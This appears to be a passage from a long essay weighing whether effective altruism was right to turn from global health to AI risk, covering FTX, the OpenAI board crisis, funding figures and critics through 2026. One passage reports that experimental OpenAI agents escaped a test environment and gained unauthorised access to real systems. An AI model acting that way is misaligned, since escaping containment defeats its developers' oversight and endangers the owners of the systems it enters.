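Lovely noticed that the OpenAI crisis was almost FTX in reverse. The effective altruists who left Alameda in 2018 had first tried to force Bankman-Fried out, but lacked the power to do it. According to Lovely, they warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, but he remained a trustee there until 2019. OpenAI's directors did have the power to remove a chief executive they distrusted, and the movement was blamed again when they used it.

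Alexander later used the two crises to argue against drawing lessons from scandals. By his account, people told effective altruists after FTX to denounce a deceptive chief executive even without proof, insist on strong boards, and say nothing until they had a good lawyer. After OpenAI, people advised them to accuse nobody without proof, beware of strong boards, and get their story out at once. He concluded that people should not change their views much because of one event. A reader on the movement's forum called his summary of the FTX criticism a strawman.

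The two cases are less contradictory than Alexander suggests. Effective altruists kept promoting Bankman-Fried after hearing complaints about him, without finding out whether they were true, and OpenAI's directors fired Altman after hearing complaints about him, without interviewing the people who could have confirmed them. A proper investigation would have helped in both cases, and it might have given the directors grounds for the firing that they could defend in public.

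But better investigations would not tell anyone whether to spend money on AI or malaria.

### The case for going back to bed nets

In December 2023 the writer Matt Johnson made the fullest case for returning to global poverty, in his Quillette history of the movement. He argued that effective altruists were leaving work that had proved effective for work whose results nobody could check. He thought it unfair to blame the movement for the OpenAI crisis, and he did not think Bankman-Fried's crimes followed from its principles.

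Johnson contrasted GiveWell's standard of evidence with that of work on AI risk. GiveWell's 37 full-time researchers spent about 50,000 hours a year on research and recommended only four top charities. Work on AI risk had few measures of success, so the people asking for money and the people granting it could go on believing in their own importance even if the whole effort was "an exalted waste of time and money". The enormous stakes made this worse, because someone who believes that humanity's survival depends on their work will find it hard to admit that the work is useless, or that another vaccination campaign should come first.

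Kaufman had raised the same problem in 2015, and Karnofsky's case for hits-based giving had not solved it.

Johnson was less convincing about the risk itself. He cited a 2022 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or something similarly bad. He asked whether GiveWell would ever rely on a survey of experts. But the survey was about the size of the problem, not whether any grant reduces it. GiveWell also needs to know how many children malaria kills before it looks at trials of nets. AI safety has no equivalent of those trials, which is a good reason to doubt the grants but not much reason to doubt the danger.

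He also borrowed an argument from the psychologist Steven Pinker that any particular outcome becomes extremely unlikely as possibilities multiply. If ten things can happen tomorrow, each can lead to ten more, and each of those to another ten, there are 1,000 paths, each with a 0.1% chance if all are equally likely. This is a fair objection to a detailed story about the year 3000, but not to a broad forecast. If 100 of the 1,000 paths end in disaster, the chance of disaster is 10%.

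Johnson's point about reputation holds up better, whoever was right about OpenAI. If the movement had kept to work such as malaria prevention, it would not have had directors at OpenAI who could be blamed. It had hoped to influence the AI industry, but by the end of 2023 people in that industry were attacking it or keeping their distance. Altman had called it an "incredibly flawed movement". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of work on AI risk, said the crisis had exposed how fragile voluntary governance schemes were when they rested on effective altruist motives.

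MacAskill had already answered a version of this criticism from Pinker. He wrote that people could support effective altruism while doubting the risk from AI, that most of the movement's money still went to global health, and that he split his own donations between causes. The grant figures support his claim about the movement's money, so Johnson overstated the extent to which the movement was taking resources away from the poor.

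Johnson added that effective altruists choose neglected causes, so if they leave, nobody else will do the work. People had made the same argument for entering AI safety when hardly anyone worked on it. By late 2023 the argument was weaker for AI safety, because governments and leading AI scientists were taking the risk seriously, but malaria had always had other funders too.

### What a list of good deeds can prove

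Alexander wrote *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* soon after the board crisis, when he thought people knew the movement only for endorsing Bankman-Fried and bungling a coup. He replied that effective altruists had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, treated 25 million cases of parasitic infection, and persuaded farms to move 400 million chickens out of cages.

The first number is rough but reasonable. The Against Malaria Foundation, which got about 90% of its income through GiveWell, estimated that its nets had prevented 185,000 deaths. Donors from the movement were also giving around $100 million a year to the Malaria Consortium, which at $5,000 per life comes to 20,000 lives a year. Adding 90% of the foundation's figure to two years of the consortium's gives a total of roughly 206,000 lives saved by the movement. Alexander compared the current rate, about 50,000 lives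 a year, with ending gun violence, AIDS and melanoma in the United States and preventing an attack on the scale of 11 September every year, which together would save 44,000 lives a year.

This is a strong reply to anyone who says that the movement has achieved nothing, but it doesn't answer Johnson's criticism. Johnson linked to Alexander's list as evidence of what effective altruism does well, and wanted more of the kind of giving that saved nearly all of those 200,000 people.

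Alexander saw the difficulty and did not want readers to excuse the AI work because of the bed nets. He argued that the same few people care about both because they choose causes by reasoning about them rather than by following the news. That may well explain why both causes belong to the same movement. But people can reason their way to one good cause and one bad one, so the success of the nets does not show that the AI work is worthwhile.

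*In defence of effective altruism*, by the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2023), defended only the principle that anyone who wants to help poor people should give them what they most need. Quiggin set aside the movement, some of whose members he thought had "bizarre and unappealing ideas". He argued that what poor people most need is usually money, because a poor family is in the best position to choose between food now and school fees or a sewing machine that would bring benefits later. He allowed for exceptions, such as a village well, which no household would buy for itself.

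One of Quiggin's readers objected that effective altruists don't believe this. They want to do the most good per dollar for anyone, which means comparing a poor family in Australia with a much poorer one elsewhere, and comparing both with every other cause. Quiggin's principle applies only after a donor has decided to help the poor. That makes it easy to accept, but a donor can't use it to judge whether that decision was right.

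The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a harder problem for Alexander. If AI matters most, a list of good deeds does not show that the movement has done more good than harm, because its effect on AI could outweigh everything else. With 8 billion people alive, raising the chance of human extinction by one in 40,000 would kill 200,000 people in expectation, as many as the nets on Alexander's list have saved. Lowering it by the same amount would save as many again in expectation.

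Alexander counted every AI entry on his list as a gain, though they could also be seen as harms. He credited effective altruists with helping to found Anthropic and to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He noted that many consider this technique the breakthrough behind ChatGPT. Someone who thinks that ChatGPT set off a reckless race would count helping to develop the technique as a harm, and perhaps helping to found Anthropic too. Alexander conceded that the movement "sometimes screws up", and that he had not separated its work from that of other people worried about AI.

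## Whether the turn to AI was a mistake: the dispute from 2024 to 2026

Johnson had urged effective altruists to return to the health charities that GiveWell recommends. Three months later the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar attacked those charities as well. In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, an essay for Wired, Wenar (2024) accused GiveWell of advertising the lives its charities save and leaving out the people they harm.

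### Harms that GiveWell left out

Wenar, who had spent a decade studying aid, compared it to a drug with side effects, though he did not claim that it never works. People sometimes fish with mosquito nets, which may deplete the fish they depend on. Charities can hire health workers away from government clinics, and governments may feel less pressure to provide health care when foreigners pay for it. In northern Nigeria, one of GiveWell's top charities pays mothers to have their children vaccinated. A bandit looking for the charity's money killed two people and kidnapped two children. GiveWell's review mentioned the attack, but its estimate of the charity's effects did not count the deaths.

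Some of these omissions matter less than Wenar suggests. In the GiveWell estimate he quotes for Guinea, $4,500 pays for 1,001 nets, of which people use 79%, and each net covers 1.8 people. That comes to about 1,420 people protected for each death prevented, a figure that already excludes unused nets. At $5,000 per life, the two killings in Nigeria would cancel the benefit of $10,000 in donations. Damage to fisheries or to a country's politics is harder to dismiss, because a trial that compares deaths in villages with and without nets would miss most of it.

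Wenar then posted *Open letter to young EAs* on the movement's forum. One effective altruist replied there that Wenar had asked readers to picture the harm donors might do, but not the likelier harm of doing nothing. If the Wired essay put some readers off giving, more children would probably die of malaria. This is a good answer to Wenar's opening line, which suggests asking effective altruists how many people they have killed, but it doesn't justify GiveWell leaving known deaths out of its calculations.

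Wenar's essay makes a simple return to bed nets harder to defend. Johnson had contrasted health work, whose results people can check, with AI work, whose results they can't. Wenar's examples show that nobody can fully check the results of health work either. Health work is still much easier to check, since trials have measured the main effect of nets and the doubts concern side effects, while even the main effect of most AI grants is unknown. But someone who accepted all of Wenar's argument would not move money from AI to GiveWell. His model was instead a friend who helps an Indonesian village build the water tanks and toilets that a local leader wanted.

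Wenar also blamed the turn to AI on rich donors. He argued that tech billionaires wanted to save the whole human race and that the philosophers changed their goals to suit them. This account doesn't fit Bankman-Fried, at least, because Beckstead argued for longtermism in 2013 and Karnofsky had made AI a priority by 2016, three years before FTX opened.

### Where the money went after 2022

In 2025, one member added up public grants in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* and at first concluded that AI and other long-term causes were squeezing funding for global health. Readers pointed out that large sums were missing, perhaps including half of Open Philanthropy's spending that year on catastrophic risks. With more data, the member withdrew some of the conclusions. GiveWell's funding was holding steady while the total grew.

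Lucas Moore of Giving What We Can gives fuller figures in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026). He estimates that organisations in and around the movement directed about $2 billion to effective charities in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. His breakdown by cause is rough, and he made it with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

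| Cause, 2025 | All organisations (about $2 billion) | Coefficient Giving (about $1 billion) | Everyone else (about $1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| Catastrophic risks, including AI | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Climate change | 5% | – | 10% |
| Other or unclear | 5% | 5% | 5% |

On these figures, giving to reduce catastrophic risks rose from about $240 million in 2024 to $600 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving gave about $500 million of the 2025 total, so most of the growth came from decisions by one grantmaker and its main funders, Moskovitz and Tuna. Among all other donors, the share of giving that went to catastrophic risks fell by half.

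Alexander Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organization's grants for technical AI safety had more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million. At $5,000 per life saved, $157 million would have prevented about 31,000 deaths from malaria. The opportunity cost of AI giving was therefore larger than when critics first raised it.

Health giving was growing quickly too. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell granted $418 million in 2025 and had passed $400 million for 2026 by July. It expected to approach or exceed $1 billion for the year. Coefficient Giving had promised GiveWell $1 billion, after earlier planning to send GiveWell's recommended programmes only a little over 10% of its 2026 giving.

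GiveWell had more to spend, so it lowered its bar for a grant from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. A programme that just clears the new bar does three-quarters as much good per dollar as one that just cleared the old one. If Coefficient moved its AI money to health as well, the bar would probably fall further, and the money would save fewer people than the $5,000 figure implies.

### Careers and attention

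Effective altruists' attention shifted further than their money. The career organisation 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It would keep its old articles online, but publish almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AI and do little or no research on careers in other causes. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and it did not have enough writers and researchers to cover both AI and other subjects well. It acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected, and that it was "taking a bet" that might fail.

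The bet was partly about timing. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed the announcement to refer to AGI "within the next decade" instead of by 2030. It now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above half. A later date weakens the case for dropping other subjects immediately, but it doesn't weaken the case that AI matters.

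A new member wrote in *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* that the change might be justified, but that the lack of transparency and consultation was worrying. Many people had first learned of the movement through 80,000 Hours' broad career advice. Anyone who wanted career advice on other causes now had to go to smaller organisations, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

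In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) proposed a "third way" for effective altruism. Some people he had met thought the movement could fade away now that AI safety was a field of its own, and others wanted to return to global health and farm animals. Under his proposal, effective altruists would continue to work on health, animals, AI safety and pandemics, and add neglected problems that advanced AI might bring. These included the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power, the effects of AI on public debate, and whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. Perhaps 15% of members would work on the added problems at first, rising to 30% or more.

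MacAskill's argument that these problems are neglected was once made for AI safety. But by 2025, he estimated, a starting researcher at some AI companies could earn around $1 million a year, including shares. Fewer people were preparing to work on AI and political power, so a newcomer might do more good there. But Kaufman's old question, how anyone would know whether they were making progress, is at least as hard to answer for these problems as for technical safety. MacAskill also conceded that there were still few organisations to employ people to work on them.

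One of the first people to take the 10% pledge saw the turn to AI as a betrayal. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, a 2026 essay, lamented that a movement that began with equal concern for every human life had largely dropped the global poor. The writer thought longtermism had produced no practical proposal that was both new and promising, since people had worked on asteroids and pandemics long before the word existed. MacAskill's latest causes looked to the writer like AI safety under another name. The essay exempted only one organisation, GiveWell, from the decline.

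A reader replied that most of the money still seemed to go to global health and animals, and Moore's figures show that about 60% did in 2025. The complaint is fairer when applied to what members discuss and what newcomers hear. MacAskill observed that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups at universities.

### What happened to the science fiction

Critics had often treated the danger from AI as fantasy. Táíwò and Stein wrote of a "robot apocalypse", and Wenar listed "psychotic robots" among the Future Fund's concerns. By 2026 that view was much harder to defend.

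METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person takes. On software tasks, the figure grew from seconds for early language models to hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. By November, METR estimated it at up to 27 hours for public models, using a newer and harder set of tasks.

Berger found the trend persuasive, though he had spent most of his time at Open Philanthropy on health and US policy and had doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he had half expected progress to slow. In March 2026 he wrote that people who expected AGI soon had predicted events much better than he had, but he noted that investors also create bubbles by extrapolating from recent trends.

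The second development came to light on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, put the number of agents at more than 1,200. The article attacks effective altruists, so its account of the escape does not depend on sympathy with their fears.

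In 2016 Karnofsky worried that AI systems might escape their developers' control, and ten years later some did. None of this proves that AI will kill everyone, since an agent that can break into a server may be unable to do anything much worse.

He was also asking for money, and these events are no evidence that the money helped. To show that it did, someone would have to estimate how dangerous AI would be now if Open Philanthropy had never funded work on it. A critic could even cite the July escape as evidence against the grants, since it followed a decade of spending on safety and happened at a company that Open Philanthropy had supported.

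One of Berger's main examples of success is MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the student project that grew into MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains cohorts of about 100 and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that a small grant helped build a profession, but weaker evidence that AI became safer. MATS accepts 4 to 7% of applicants, so some of its fellows were probably able enough to enter the field without it.

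### Anthropic's money

Anthropic complicated the argument about opportunity cost, because effective altruists might now gain more money from AI than they had spent on it. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took Giving What We Can's 10% pledge as a student, according to Moore. Karnofsky now works on safety there.

FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic before it collapsed. In 2024 its bankruptcy estate sold the shares for about $1.3 billion, and the proceeds went towards repaying customers and other creditors. The investment was lucky for them, but its profit is no evidence that the Future Fund's grants did any good.

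Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. Scharpf (2026) pointed out in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about Bankman-Fried's fraud, on the day of the listing.

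Defenders can argue that this wealth will eventually buy far more malaria nets than AI grants ever displaced. Coefficient Giving is already spending more on health, partly so that charities can grow before billions in new donations arrive, according to its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026).

Coefficient also warned that the total is the product of three very uncertain numbers: the value of the donors' assets, the share they give away soon, and the share of those gifts that goes to health. If the assets are worth $100 billion, the donors soon give away 10%, and 30% of that goes to health, the total is $3 billion. If each number is half as large, the total is $375 million.

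Even a huge donation would not settle whether Anthropic had been good for the world. Scharpf noted that Anthropic itself warned investors at length in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If the founders gave $5 billion to malaria charities and saved a million people, the company's effect on AI could still outweigh the gift, as with Alexander's list of good deeds. Changing the chance of human extinction by one in 8,000, up or down, would matter as much as saving those million people.

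The philosopher Émile Torres, a persistent critic of the movement, saw the new money as a threat. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warned that its listing would bring the movement billions. Torres recalled that MacAskill had encouraged Bankman-Fried to get rich in order to give, and that Effective Ventures had spent $18.5 million on a manor house in Oxfordshire. These are reasons to worry about how effective altruists handle sudden wealth, whether they focus on AI or only on malaria.

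Connor Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), published on the day of the listing, that effective altruists were now too entangled with AI companies, and too willing to let AI take over the future, to restrain the industry. He wanted humanists to take the lead instead. If a safety group's donors hold Anthropic shares, a law that slows Anthropic down may also shrink the group's budget. People who take the danger from AI most seriously have the most reason to want watchdogs whose funders don't profit from AI, so this conflict of interest is not an argument for going back to bed nets.

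### The attack from Washington

Williams thought effective altruists were too close to the industry to restrain it, but the Trump administration thought they were restraining it too much. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described a series of attacks that September. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous". Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demands to drop its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

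President Trump had just rejected calls for an international slowdown in AI development. According to Forlini, the administration feared that regulation would help China and that a slowdown would hurt a stock market lifted by AI companies. Attacking effective altruism was a way to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation. By then the worry had spread far beyond the movement. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

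Wang made a more detailed case in October in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. A week after OpenAI disclosed the July escape, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Wang argued that effective altruists had planned the campaign, and traced links between the movement and two nonprofits that supported the letter. Shared donors and former employers show that the organisers moved in the same circles, but they are weak evidence of a premeditated plan. One link is an organiser who was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the Future Fund. The organiser held that post from 2024 to 2025, after the fund had collapsed.

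These critics objected to AI regulation rather than to neglect of the poor. They would have made the same complaint if all the money for AI safety had come from people who would never have given to a malaria charity. The administration had itself cut foreign aid. By July 2026, GiveWell had spent about $50 million that year on urgent gaps left by aid cuts, including in HIV treatment and malaria prevention.

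Scharpf, by contrast, came to the subject as an economist whose organisation makes affordable menstrual pads from banana fibre in Rwanda. In her December essay she objected that Silicon Valley had taken the credit for methods that development economists invented. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee had tested anti-poverty programmes in randomised trials years before effective altruism existed, and they won a Nobel prize for this work in 2019. She is right about the history, but it is no argument against funding programmes that did well in such trials. Effective altruists have not ignored development economists either. Coefficient Giving hired Justin Sandefur from the Center for Global Development, a research institute, to lead its fund for economic growth.

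Her objection to the pledges is more serious. Bankman-Fried had also promised to give away his fortune, and she argued that promising to give away billions does not excuse making them recklessly.
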